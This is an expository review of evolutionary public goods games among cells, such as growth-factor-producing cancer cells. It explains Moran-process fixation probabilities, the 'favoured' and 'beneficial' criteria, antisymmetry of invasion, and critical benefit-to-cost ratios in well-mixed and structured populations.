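# Population structure and global updating in evolutionary public goods games: when cooperation is favoured and when it is beneficial

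## The game, the population and the rules of replacement

A public goods game models a group in which some members, called cooperators, bear a cost to produce a benefit that all members share. Defectors take the benefit without bearing the cost. Economists study such goods because self-interested people tend to overuse a common resource. In biology the game belongs to evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, and its players need not reason. An individual inherits its behaviour, and its payoff changes how likely it is to reproduce. Coggan and Page (2022), in *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, point out that a strategy in this sense is a phenotype, such as whether a cell makes a certain molecule.

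A defector contributes nothing, so it does better than a cooperator in the same group. Whether defectors take over depends on the size of the benefit relative to the cost, on which individuals share a group, and on whether a newborn replaces a nearby individual or a distant one.

Cell biologists took up the game because cancer cells secrete growth factors, molecules that diffuse out of the cell and help other cells survive or divide. Archetti (2013), in *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*, gives the examples of insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), which protects cells from programmed death, and VEGF, which stimulates the growth of blood vessels. Making a growth factor uses a cell's resources, and neighbours that make none can still use it. In 2013 Archetti knew of only one growth factor, FGF, for which anyone had shown this cooperation directly. Two years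 later Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, showed it for IGF-II in pancreatic tumour cells. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* fits a model to the same experiments. In them, the benefit of producing IGF-II is smaller when the culture medium contains more serum, which supplies nutrients whether or not cells produce IGF-II.

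Many common cancers begin in epithelia, the sheets of cells that line organs. In a simple epithelium, which is one cell thick, each cell touches about six others, so a cell and its neighbours form a group of seven, the smallest sensible group for a growth factor. Archetti lets the group include every cell within the growth factor's diffusion range, which can make it much larger.

### Payoffs in a group of seven

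Suppose each cooperator in a group of seven pays a cost of 1, and every member receives a benefit of 3 if all seven cooperate. In the simplest version, the benefit is proportional to the number of cooperators, so each cooperator adds 3/7, or about 0.43, to what every member receives. With four cooperators, each member receives 1.71. The three defectors keep the full 1.71, while the four cooperators are left with 0.71 after paying the cost.

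Members of a group made up entirely of cooperators earn 2 each, while members of a group of defectors earn 0, so everyone would be better off if everyone paid. Yet any single cooperator gains by not paying. In a group with four cooperators, if one stops paying, each member's share of the benefit falls from 1.71 to 1.29, but that individual saves the cost of 1 and so earns 1.29 instead of 0.71.

The general form needs a few symbols. Let N be the size of the group, c the cost of cooperating and b the full benefit, which each member receives when all N cooperate. A benefit function β gives the fraction of b that a group produces when a given share of its members cooperate, with β(0) = 0 and β(1) = 1. Renton and Page (2021), in *Cooperative success in epithelial public goods games*, then write the payoffs for a player with j cooperators among its N − 1 co-players as

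- cooperator: b·β((j + 1)/N) − c
- defector: b·β(j/N)

The cooperator has j + 1 in its formula because it counts itself.

Three kinds of benefit function are common in the literature. The linear game, which is also the N-person prisoner's dilemma, uses β(x) = x, as in the example above. In a threshold game, the group gets nothing until the share of cooperators reaches a set level, and the full benefit b from that level up. An S-shaped benefit rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Renton and Page build theirs from the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(s(h − x))), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest when the share of cooperators is h, and s sets how steep it is there. As s approaches 0, the curve becomes the straight line of the linear game, and as s grows without limit, it becomes the step of the threshold game.

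The S-shaped function is probably the most realistic of these for cells. Archetti argues for it because the effects of enzymes saturate and signalling pathways often switch on over a narrow range of concentrations. Renton and Page cite experiments in which the growth rate of pancreatic cancer cells followed an S-shaped curve as the concentration of IGF-II rose. Coggan and Page know of no linear public good observed in living tissue. The linear game is still used because it is the easiest to calculate with, and its results serve as a reference point.

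The table gives the payoffs for a group of seven with b = 3 and c = 1, first for the linear game and then for a threshold game in which at least half the group must cooperate.

| Cooperators in the group | Linear: cooperator | Linear: defector | Threshold: cooperator | Threshold: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.57 | 0.43 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.86 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.29 | −1 | 0 |
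| 4 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 2.14 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | – | 2 | – |

In every row, the defector's payoff is higher than the cooperator's by exactly 1, the cost, whatever the benefit function. A defector that starts to cooperate moves to the cooperator's column one row down, since the group now has one more cooperator. In the linear game, this switch always lowers its payoff by 0.57. In the threshold game, the switch usually lowers its payoff by 1, but raises it by 2 if the group already has three cooperators, because its contribution takes the group over the threshold.

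In the linear game, the change in a player's payoff from switching strategy doesn't depend on what the rest of its group does. A cooperator's contribution raises the benefit of every member, including the cooperator, by b/N, so its net cost is c − b/N. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 7, the net cost is 0.57. With b = 8, the cooperator gets back 8/7, more than it contributed. Self-interest and group interest therefore conflict only while b/c is below N. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, describes the case where b/c exceeds N as by-product mutualism: individuals contribute for their own sake and the others benefit incidentally. Even then, a defector earns more than the cooperators in its own group, but it would earn still more by cooperating, and cooperators take over in a large population whose groups form at random.

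Hauert also explains the effect of N by treating one linear public goods game among N players, in a population with random groups, as N − 1 two-player games. In each, a cooperator pays c(N − b/c)/(N(N − 1)) to help its partner, a cost that falls to zero at b/c = N. At a fixed b/c, the net cost of cooperating rises with group size, because the cooperator recovers a smaller share of what it produces. Many papers write b/c as a synergy factor r, by which the group multiplies its members' contributions before dividing them equally. In the linear game, the two are equal.

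### Births, deaths and fixation

Besides payoffs, an evolutionary model needs a rule for who reproduces and who dies. Most work on finite populations uses some version of the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. At each step one individual produces an offspring of its own type and one individual dies, so the population size Z stays constant. In the basic version every individual is equally likely to die, while the chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) compares the choice of parent to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger sections.

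Renton and Page set fitness equal to 1 + δ × payoff, where δ, the strength of selection, is a small positive number (0.025 in their simulations). In the linear group of seven with four cooperators, a cooperator then has a fitness of 1.018 and a defector 1.043, so a defector is about 2.5% more likely than a cooperator to be the next parent. Other papers write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, which gives the same results when w and δ are very small.

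In an infinitely large population with random groups, the share of cooperators in a linear game with b/c below N falls steadily to zero from any starting point. In a finite population, a run of lucky births can still increase their share. Without new mutations, one type eventually takes over the whole population, and a mutant's fixation probability is the chance that its descendants do so. Researchers judge a cooperator's success by comparing its fixation probability with that of a neutral mutant or of a lone defector among cooperators.

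A neutral mutant is one whose type makes no difference to fitness. Its fixation probability, the chance that its descendants take over the whole population, is 1/Z. This is because everyone alive in the distant future will descend from just one of the Z individuals alive today, and if all have the same prospects, each has a 1/Z chance of being that ancestor.

For mutants that do differ in fitness, Traulsen and Hauert derive the fixation probability step by step. Let φₙ be the probability that the mutant type takes over when n individuals carry it, so that φ is 0 when n = 0 and 1 when n = Z. In one step n can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. Write γₙ for the probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise. Then the increase in φ from n to n + 1 equals the increase from n − 1 to n, multiplied by γₙ. All the increases together must add up to 1, and the first of them, from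 zero mutants to one, is the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant. It follows that

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the sum has Z terms and the last is the product of all Z − 1 ratios. For a neutral mutant every γ is 1, the sum is Z, and ρ is 1/Z again. When groups form at random, γₙ is the average fitness of the residents divided by that of the mutants.

Chance still affects which type takes over. In a population of 100, a mutant with a constant 1% fitness advantage has a fixation probability of about 1.6%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. A mutant with a 1% disadvantage takes over in about 0.6% of cases. In a public goods game, the advantage changes with the number of cooperators, so the formula needs a separate γ for every n.

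The formula applies only when the number of mutants alone determines the chances that this number rises or falls. In a two-dimensional tissue, those chances also depend on where the mutants are, so researchers average over many arrangements or run simulations. Traulsen and Hauert also note that in games where the two types would coexist in an infinite population, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size. A fixation probability may therefore describe an event that would take longer than the lifetime of any real tissue.

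The exact expression is also awkward to work with. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* notes that finding when ρ exceeds the neutral value means solving polynomials whose degree grows with the population. That paper and most later ones therefore study weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change fitness only slightly. In that limit the fixation probability is 1/Z plus δ times a number that depends on the payoffs, the population's structure and the rule of replacement. The mutant is more likely to fix than a neutral one when that number is positive. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) defines a result as holding under weak selection if it holds to first order in the strength of selection as that strength goes to zero.

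Weak selection is a reasonable assumption for a mutation with a small effect on a cell whose growth has many other influences. We can infer little from it about strong selection. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) explains that under strong selection, the conditions for a strategy to resist invasion approach those for an infinite population. When selection is weak and the population is also very large, the order in which one takes the two limits can change how a mutant compares with a neutral one, as *The limits of weak selection and large population size* shows. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the weak-selection method to populations with more than two types.

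### Who plays with whom, and who replaces whom

A model with spatial structure must specify which individuals form the group that sets a player's payoff and which individuals compete to leave offspring in a given place. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) distinguish the two in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. The population structure determines the first, and the structure and the update rule together determine the second.

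A well-mixed population has no structure, so each individual's co-players are a random sample of everyone else, and an offspring can replace anybody. The group size N can then take any value up to Z.

On a ring, or cycle, individuals are arranged in a closed loop and each has two neighbours. A group consists of an individual and its two neighbours, so N = 3. The ring is a poor model of most tissues, but it can often be solved exactly because the descendants of one mutant form a single unbroken block.

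A lattice is a regular grid in which every individual has the same number of neighbours, k, so that N = k + 1. On a square lattice k is 4. On a sheet of hexagonal cells k is 6, which makes the sheet the usual model of an epithelium. Renton and Page call it the hexagonal lattice. It has the same connections as the triangular lattice of Perc and colleagues, who draw the individuals as points.

A Voronoi tessellation gives a less regular sheet. It starts from a scatter of points, the centres of the cells, and each cell covers the area closer to its own centre than to any other. The cells are polygons, and two cells are neighbours if they touch. A cell has six neighbours on average and very rarely fewer than four or more than eight. In Renton and Page's tissue model, neighbouring cells exert spring-like forces on one another that move their centres, so a cell's neighbours change over time.

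On all these networks a player's payoff comes from one group, made up of the player and its neighbours. Two neighbours therefore have overlapping groups and may receive different benefits. In many of the lattice models that Perc and colleagues review, each player instead takes part in its own group and in the groups centred on each of its neighbours, and adds up all the payoffs. Numerical thresholds from the two kinds of model therefore cannot be compared directly.

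The birth-death and death-birth rules are forms of local updating, in which each offspring replaces a neighbour of its parent. Under the birth-death rule, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under the death-birth rule, a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with probability proportional to its fitness.

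Under global updating, where a death occurs does not depend on where the birth occurs. One individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and another, chosen at random from the whole population, dies. On a fixed network, this leaves a gap in one place and a newborn in another. The shift rule chooses a path between the two and moves every individual on it along by one position, which opens a space beside the parent. The tissue model has no fixed positions. A dividing cell leaves two daughters close together, a cell elsewhere disappears, and the forces between cells rearrange the sheet. Renton and Page call this the decoupled rule. In other models, the game affects who dies instead of who reproduces.

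## What "favoured" and "beneficial" mean

Let ρC be the fixation probability of one cooperator among defectors, and ρD that of one defector among cooperators. The two invasions have opposite starting points, so their probabilities need not add up to 1, and both are usually small. Renton and Page use them to define two measures of success:

- cooperation is beneficial if ρC > 1/Z, the fixation probability of a neutral mutant
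- cooperation is favoured if ρC > ρD

The same definitions apply to defection, with the letters swapped. Only one of the two types can be favoured, but it is possible for both or neither to be beneficial. The following invented probabilities illustrate the four combinations in a population of 100, where a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1%.

| ρC | ρD | Cooperation beneficial? | Cooperation favoured? |
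|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.7% | yes | yes |
| 1.3% | 1.6% | yes | no |
| 0.7% | 0.4% | no | yes |
| 0.6% | 1.4% | no | no |

If cooperation is beneficial but not favoured, defection is beneficial too. If cooperation is favoured but not beneficial, a lone defector is also less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

### One invasion and the long run

Suppose a tissue consists of cells that make no growth factor, and a mutation turns one of them into a producer. If cooperation is beneficial, the mutant's descendants are more likely to fill the tissue than they would have been without the mutation. The advantage is modest, and with a ρC of 1.3% they still die out in 98.7% of cases.

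Renton and Page consider "beneficial" the more relevant measure for a single invasion. They find "favoured" less clear, because it compares a producer invading non-producers with a non-producer invading producers. A tissue that begins without producers may never go through the second invasion.

The comparison makes more sense for a population that switches type repeatedly. Suppose offspring occasionally mutate into the other type, but so rarely that each mutant's descendants take over or die out before the next mutant appears. The population then almost always consists of a single type, switching from defectors to cooperators at a rate proportional to ρC and back at a rate proportional to ρD. Over a long time, switches in the two directions are equally common, so the population spends a share ρC/(ρC + ρD) of its time as all cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under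 weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) gives this result for populations of any fixed size and structure. With the numbers in the third row of the table, the share is 64%, even though a lone cooperator is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

Cooperators are therefore more common in the long run exactly when cooperation is favoured, provided that mutations are equally common in both directions. This may well not be true in cells, because a mutation can usually destroy the ability to make a molecule more easily than restore it. If mutations to defection were ten times as common as mutations to cooperation, the 64% would fall to 15%. McAvoy and Allen consider a related case, in which mutants of the two types tend to appear in different places, and compare the share of time with its value under neutral drift instead of with one half.

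The long run also takes a long time to reach, because with a ρC of 0.7%, about 140 cooperator mutants must appear, on average, before one takes over. A large microbial population might go through many such takeovers, but a tumour almost certainly doesn't.

### Where the two measures come from

Both measures go back to work on finite populations by Martin Nowak, Christine Taylor, Drew Fudenberg and Akira Sasaki. Nowak and colleagues introduced the comparison with 1/Z to explain how cooperation could start in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They considered a population that always defects and a single player using tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. This player loses a little in each first round, so it does slightly worse than the defectors. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share already exceeds a threshold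 called the invasion barrier. In a finite population, the descendants of a single tit-for-tat player can pass this threshold by chance.

Nowak and colleagues found that in a large population under weak selection, a lone tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if the barrier is below 1/3. This is the one-third law. They showed that the barrier is below 1/3 when pairs play more than three rounds on average, given payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

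That paper doesn't compare the two opposite invasions. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, calculate both fixation probabilities and compare each with 1/Z, the probability for a neutral mutant. They write that selection "favors change" if both probabilities exceed 1/Z and "opposes change" if neither does. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product, over every possible number of mutants, of one type's fitness divided by the other's. For the long-run interpretation, they cite a companion paper by Fudenberg, Nowak and Taylor, which calculates how much time the population spends in each state as mutation becomes ever rarer.

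Renton (2021), in *Evolutionary games between epithelial cells*, puts the conditions for two-player games side by side. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, cooperation is

- beneficial if R + 2S > T + 2P
- favoured if R + S > T + P

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so neither condition can hold. In the repeated game, the same conditions apply to the total payoffs of tit-for-tat and always-defect. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat is favoured when pairs play more than 2.5 rounds on average, but beneficial only when they play more than 3. A strategy is favoured when its invasion barrier is below 1/2.

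These conditions depend on weak selection. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, an individual's fitness equals its payoff, so selection is strong. Type A earns 2.9 against itself and 1.8 against type B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against itself. The barrier for A is 2/9, so under weak selection A would be beneficial in any large population. Taylor and colleagues find that it is beneficial only in populations of 10 to 76. From 77 upwards, neither type is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, because chance matters less in a large population and a lone A almost never gets past the barrier. A is still much more likely to take over than B, so it remains favoured.

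### Different uses of "favoured"

Many papers use "favoured" for what Renton and Page call beneficial. Nowak and colleagues write that selection "favors" one type replacing another when its fixation probability exceeds 1/Z, and much of the literature on networks does the same. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, use the word in this sense when they calculate how large the synergy factor must be on a given network. Their critical values are therefore thresholds for cooperation to be beneficial in Renton and Page's terms. Renton and Page used "favoured" for a fixation probability above 1/Z in a 2019 paper on two-player games in the tissue model, and later reserved it for ρC > ρD. McAvoy and Allen also use it for ρC > ρD.

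Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, study networks on which the game between two neighbours can change between rounds. They report both measures, calling ρC > 1/Z the absolute measure of success and ρC > ρD the relative one. These names are clearer, but the paper still describes cooperation as favoured when ρC > 1/Z. Readers comparing critical ratios across papers therefore have to check which inequality each one uses.

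### When the two measures agree

The difference in usage does not matter in games where the two measures always agree. Renton and Page cite *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) for the observation that the measures sometimes agree, and prove a general condition for agreement, which they call antisymmetry of invasion.

Consider a game between types A and B in which every player has k co-players. Take the payoff of an A-player with j A co-players, and add the payoff of a B-player with k − j A co-players. The condition holds if this sum is the same number, Q, for every j from 0 to k. Under global updating and weak selection, it then follows that

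ρA − 1/Z = 1/Z − ρB.

ρA and ρB differ from the neutral value 1/Z by equal amounts in opposite directions. If A is beneficial (ρA > 1/Z), then ρB is below 1/Z, so A is also favoured (ρA > ρB). Conversely, if A is favoured, ρA must be above 1/Z, so A is beneficial.

The proof pairs each history in which A spreads from a single player to the whole population with a mirror image in which B does. A history lists who reproduced and who died at each step, and its mirror image keeps every birth and death but swaps everyone's type. An A-player with j A co-players becomes a B-player with k − j A co-players, so its payoff changes from π to Q − π. Every other player's payoff changes in the same way, and so does the population's average payoff.

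Under global updating, selection makes a step more likely than under neutral drift if the parent's payoff is above the population average, and less likely if it is below. Swapping the types turns a payoff above the average into one equally far below it. So if selection makes a history 1% more likely than under neutral drift, it makes the mirror image, the same history with the types swapped, 1% less likely. Adding up all the histories in which A takes over, and all their mirror images, gives the equation.

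The linear public goods game meets the condition. A cooperator with j cooperating co-players earns b(j + 1)/(k + 1) − c, and a defector with k − j cooperating co-players earns b(k − j)/(k + 1). These payoffs add up to b − c for every j and k, so the result still holds in a tissue where cells have different numbers of neighbours. In a group of seven with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with three cooperating co-players earns 0.71 and a defector with three earns 1.29, for a total of 2. The total is the same for a cooperator with none, who earns −0.57, and a defector with six, who earns 2.57.

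The threshold game that requires at least four of the seven players to cooperate also passes the test, as does any S-shaped benefit that is steepest at one half. The game fails the test if two cooperators are enough. A cooperator with no cooperating co-players then earns −1 and a defector with six earns 3, for a sum of 2, but a cooperator with one cooperating co-player earns 2 and a defector with five earns 3, for a sum of 5.

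For two-player games, the condition reduces to R + P = S + T. Game theorists call this equal gains from switching, because a player's payoff changes by the same amount when it switches strategy, whatever its partner does. In a well-mixed population, the two measures always agree for such a game, even under strong selection. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which one type is both beneficial and favoured in every population of up to 15, and the other type is both in every larger population.

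Renton and Page state their theorem for global updating, but the mirror argument holds whenever each step's probability depends on differences between payoffs. Under weak selection, the birth-death and death-birth rules also meet this condition on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. A critical ratio for the linear game on a lattice is therefore the same whichever measure a paper uses.

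The gain and loss are equal only in the limit of weak selection. In a well-mixed population of 100, a constant fitness advantage of 0.1% raises a mutant's fixation probability by 0.050 percentage points from the neutral 1%, and a disadvantage of 0.1% lowers it by 0.049. With an advantage or disadvantage of 1%, the gain is 0.57 points and the loss is 0.42.

### Why the measures can disagree

In games without this symmetry, the two measures give different weights to the stages of an invasion. Let Δ(n) be the average payoff of the A-players minus that of the B-players when n of the Z individuals are A. Under global updating and weak selection, Renton and Page's formulas for the two fixation probabilities can be written as

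- ρA ≈ 1/Z + (δ/Z²) × the sum of (Z − n)·Δ(n)
- ρB ≈ 1/Z − (δ/Z²) × the sum of n·Δ(n)

where both sums run from n = 1 to n = Z − 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

ρA − ρB ≈ (δ/Z) × the sum of Δ(n).

A is favoured if its average payoff advantage is positive when every stage of the invasion counts equally, and beneficial if the average is positive when the stage with n A-players has weight Z − n, so that early stages count most. The weight falls with n because most invasions fail early. For neutral mutants, the average number of times their descendants pass through a population with n mutants is proportional to Z − n. A payoff advantage at n = 5 therefore affects many more invasions than the same advantage at n = 95. The formulas are exact to first order in δ in a well-mixed population but approximate in a tissue, where Δ(n) is an average over many simulated arrangements.

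The one-third law follows from these weights. In a large well-mixed population playing a two-player game, Δ(n) is a straight line, so its plain average is its value at the midpoint. A is therefore favoured if it earns more than B when it makes up half the population. The average with weights Z − n is the value a third of the way along, so A is beneficial if it earns more than B when it makes up a third of the population.

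If A does worse than B when rare and better when common, A is favoured but not beneficial when the invasion barrier lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If A does better when rare and worse when common, an infinite population would settle into a stable mixture, and A is beneficial but not favoured when its share of that mixture lies between 1/3 and 1/2. In groups of more than two, Δ(n) is usually a curve, so these fractions no longer apply and one has to calculate the sums.

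Renton and Page illustrate the disagreement with the two extremes of the threshold game. In the first, a single cooperator is enough to give its whole group the benefit. In a large population of defectors, a lone cooperator always receives the benefit, while most defectors receive nothing. In a population of cooperators, a lone defector receives the same benefit as everyone else without paying the cost. Each type does well when rare, so both can be beneficial, and at moderate values of b/c cooperation is beneficial without being favoured.

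When a group receives the benefit only if all its members cooperate, a lone cooperator bears the cost and gets nothing back. A lone defector deprives its own group, including itself, of the benefit, while cooperators in other groups still receive it. Each type does badly when rare, so both may fail to be beneficial, even when b/c is high enough for cooperation to be favoured. Taylor and colleagues prove that, for two-player games in a well-mixed population, both types can be less likely than a neutral mutant to take over only if a single mutant of either type has lower fitness than the residents.

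## Critical ratios in a well-mixed population

Cooperators in a well-mixed population gain nothing from living near one another. The values of b/c at which cooperation becomes favoured or beneficial in such a population are therefore the baseline for measuring the effect of a ring, lattice or tissue structure.

### The structure-coefficient rule

Call the two types A and B. In the recursion for the fixation probability φₙ, the first increase, from n = 0 to n = 1, is ρA. The last, from n = Z − 1 to n = Z, is the chance that A fails to take over when only one B-player is left, which is ρB. Multiplying ρA by all the γₙ therefore gives ρB, and

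ρA/ρB = the product of T⁺(n)/T⁻(n) over n = 1, 2, …, Z − 1,

where T⁺(n) and T⁻(n) are the probabilities that n rises or falls by one in a single step. In a well-mixed population, each ratio is the average fitness of the A-players divided by that of the B-players. Under weak selection, this is about 1 + δΔ(n), where Δ(n) is again A's average payoff minus B's. Multiplying many numbers that are all close to 1 amounts to adding up their differences from 1, so

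ρA/ρB ≈ 1 + δ × the sum of Δ(n).

The next step is to write Δ(n) in terms of the payoffs of the game. Let aⱼ be the payoff of an A-player with j A-players among its k = N − 1 co-players, and bⱼ the payoff of a B-player with j A co-players. (The subscript distinguishes bⱼ from b, the full benefit.) An A-player draws its co-players from the other n − 1 A-players and the Z − n B-players, so the chance that exactly j of them are A-players is

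fⱼ(n) = C(n − 1, j) × C(Z − n, k − j) / C(Z − 1, k),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The same formula covers B-players if the two types swap roles. The chance that a B-player has j B co-players when there are n B-players is also fⱼ(n), and its payoff is then bₖ₋ⱼ. Over a whole invasion, n takes every value from 1 to Z − 1 for both types. Adding up Δ(n) therefore gives each aⱼ and each bₖ₋ⱼ the same weight, σⱼ, which is the sum of fⱼ(n) over all n. A is favoured when

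σ₀(a₀ − bₖ) + σ₁(a₁ − bₖ₋₁) + … + σₖ(aₖ − b₀) > 0.

Each bracket compares an A-player and a B-player that have the same number of co-players of their own type. The weights σⱼ, called structure coefficients, depend on the population structure and the update rule but not on the payoffs, so the same coefficients apply to any game with the same group size. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, extended this kind of rule from two-player games to groups of any size.

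A counting argument gives the coefficients for a well-mixed population. Suppose we choose N numbers from the list 1, 2, …, Z. If the (j + 1)th smallest is n, then j of the others come from the n − 1 smaller numbers and k − j from the Z − n larger ones. There are C(n − 1, j) × C(Z − n, k − j) such choices, which is the numerator of fⱼ(n). Summing over n from 1 to Z counts each choice of N numbers exactly once, so the total is C(Z, N) for every j.

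An invasion ends when n reaches Z, however, so the term for n = Z doesn't belong in the sum. That term is zero unless all the co-players are A-players, so only the last coefficient changes. After dividing by a common factor, Renton and Page give the coefficients as

- σⱼ = 1 for j from 0 to N − 2
- σⱼ = (Z − N)/Z for j = N − 1

With Z = 100 and N = 7, the first six coefficients are 1 and the last is 0.93.

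### When cooperation is favoured

Now let A be the cooperators and B the defectors. In a group of seven, the first six brackets of the rule contain the cooperators' benefits b·β(1/7), b·β(2/7) and so on up to b·β(6/7). They also contain the defectors' benefits, which are the same six numbers in reverse order, with a minus sign. Because the six coefficients are equal, all the benefits cancel and only the cost remains, six times over. The last bracket compares a group of seven cooperators with a group of seven defectors, and comes to b − c. Cooperation is therefore favoured when

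0.93(b − c) − 6c > 0,

or when b/c is above 6.93/0.93 = 7.45. For any N and Z, the same steps give the critical ratio

b/c > N(Z − 1)/(Z − N).

As Renton points out, the result depends on the benefit function only through its end points, which are fixed at β(0) = 0 and β(1) = 1.

The threshold game shows why the shape of the benefit function makes no difference. If a group needs m cooperators, a player's choice changes the benefit it receives only when exactly m − 1 of its co-players cooperate. This is likely early in an invasion by cooperators if m is small, and late if m is large. In a large population, if every share of cooperators counts equally, a player with six co-players is equally likely to have any number of cooperators from 0 to 6 among them. Its choice therefore matters with an average probability of 1/7, whatever m is, and its average return from cooperating is b/7. Any other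 benefit function is a series of smaller steps that add up to the same total, so the average return is still b/7, although the shape affects when during the invasion the return comes.

In a large population, the critical ratio for the linear game is N, the point at which the game becomes by-product mutualism. Random grouping therefore does not help cooperators overcome the dilemma.

The critical ratio is higher in smaller populations because players cannot be their own co-players. With groups of seven, it is 7.04 in a population of 1,000, 7.45 in one of 100 and 10.2 in one of 20. If half of a population of 100 are cooperators, a cooperator draws its six co-players from 49 cooperators and 50 defectors, while a defector draws from 50 cooperators and 49 defectors. In the linear game, this reduces the return on a contribution from b/N to b(Z − N)/(N(Z − 1)) at every stage of the invasion. When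 N equals Z, everyone is in the same group, so a defector always earns c more than a cooperator and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

Groups in a real tissue vary in size. Renton and Page calculate that if groups form at random but have the same spread of sizes as in their tissue model, the critical ratio is 7.35 instead of 7.45. It falls slightly because the higher return to each contributor in small groups outweighs the lower return in large ones. They conclude that variation on this scale has a negligible effect.

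### When cooperation is beneficial

Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, found that in a large well-mixed population under weak selection, A is beneficial when

N(a₀ − b₀) + (N − 1)(a₁ − b₁) + … + 1·(aₖ − bₖ) > 0.

The large-population result is credited to Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*. Each bracket compares two players with the same co-players, and the weight is highest for groups with few A-players, the groups a rare mutant meets. For N = 2, this weighted condition is the one-third law. With equal weights, it would be the large-population condition for A to be favoured.

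In a public goods game, the bracket for j cooperating co-players is b[β((j + 1)/N) − β(j/N)] − c, the extra benefit from one more cooperator minus the cost. The costs add up to c × (N + (N − 1) + … + 1), or cN(N + 1)/2. Among the benefits, β(i/N) appears N − i + 1 times with a plus sign and N − i times with a minus sign, which leaves it once. So cooperation is beneficial when

b/c > N(N + 1) / (2 × [β(1/N) + β(2/N) + … + β(1)]).

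The sum in square brackets measures how much benefit the group produces across all its possible compositions. In the linear game it is (N + 1)/2, so the critical ratio is N, the same as the ratio for cooperation to be favoured. If a few cooperators already produce most of the benefit, the sum is larger and the critical ratio is below N. If most of the benefit requires many cooperators, the critical ratio is above N.

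For an S-shaped benefit with steepness s = 10 in a group of seven, the formula gives a critical ratio for cooperation to be beneficial of 4.8 when the curve is steepest at a cooperator share of h = 0.2, and 12.7 when it is steepest at h = 0.8. The critical ratio for cooperation to be favoured is 7 in both cases. Renton and Page also calculate that, in a well-mixed population, the ratio for being beneficial rises with h as long as the curve is steep enough.

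Gokhale and Traulsen also give the condition for a finite population. In a public goods game, the critical ratio for cooperation to be beneficial is multiplied by (Z − 1)/(Z − N), the same factor as for cooperation to be favoured. In a population of Z = 100 with groups of N = 7, both ratios are therefore about 6% higher than in a very large population.

The weighted condition also holds beyond the Moran process. *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One‐Third Law of Evolution* (2011) shows that it is the same for all exchangeable models in which the ancestry of a large neutral population follows Kingman's coalescent. In an exchangeable model, all individuals have the same reproductive prospects without selection. In Kingman's coalescent, lines of descent traced back in time merge only two at a time, which excludes populations where a single parent sometimes produces a large fraction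 of the next generation.

### A benefit that needs m cooperators

In a threshold game where the group needs at least m cooperators, the benefits β(i/N) are 0 for i < m and 1 for i ≥ m, so they add up to N − m + 1. The critical ratio for cooperation to be beneficial is then N(N + 1)/(2(N − m + 1)), or 28/(8 − m) in a group of seven. The table gives the ratios for a large population.

| Cooperators needed, m | Beneficial above | Favoured above | At b/c = 5 | At b/c = 10 |
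|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | beneficial only | both |
| 2 | 4.67 | 7 | beneficial only | both |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7 | neither | both |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | neither | both |
| 5 | 9.33 | 7 | neither | both |
| 6 | 14 | 7 | neither | favoured only |
| 7 | 28 | 7 | neither | favoured only |

The two ratios agree at m = 4, where the game has the symmetry that Renton and Page call antisymmetry of invasion.

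With m = 1, b/c = 5, a cost of 1 and a population of 100, a lone cooperator always has the benefit and earns 4. Each defector has only a 6% chance of sharing a group with it, so defectors earn 0.30 on average. This large early advantage makes cooperation beneficial. In a large population, however, the advantage disappears once cooperators make up 24%, because most groups then contain a cooperator and further contributions add nothing. A lone defector earns 5 while the cooperators around it earn 4. This advantage is smaller, but it shrinks very little until defectors are a majority. With δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1.01% and a lone defector with a probability of about 1.04%. Both exceed the neutral probability of 1%, so both strategies are beneficial, but defection is favoured.

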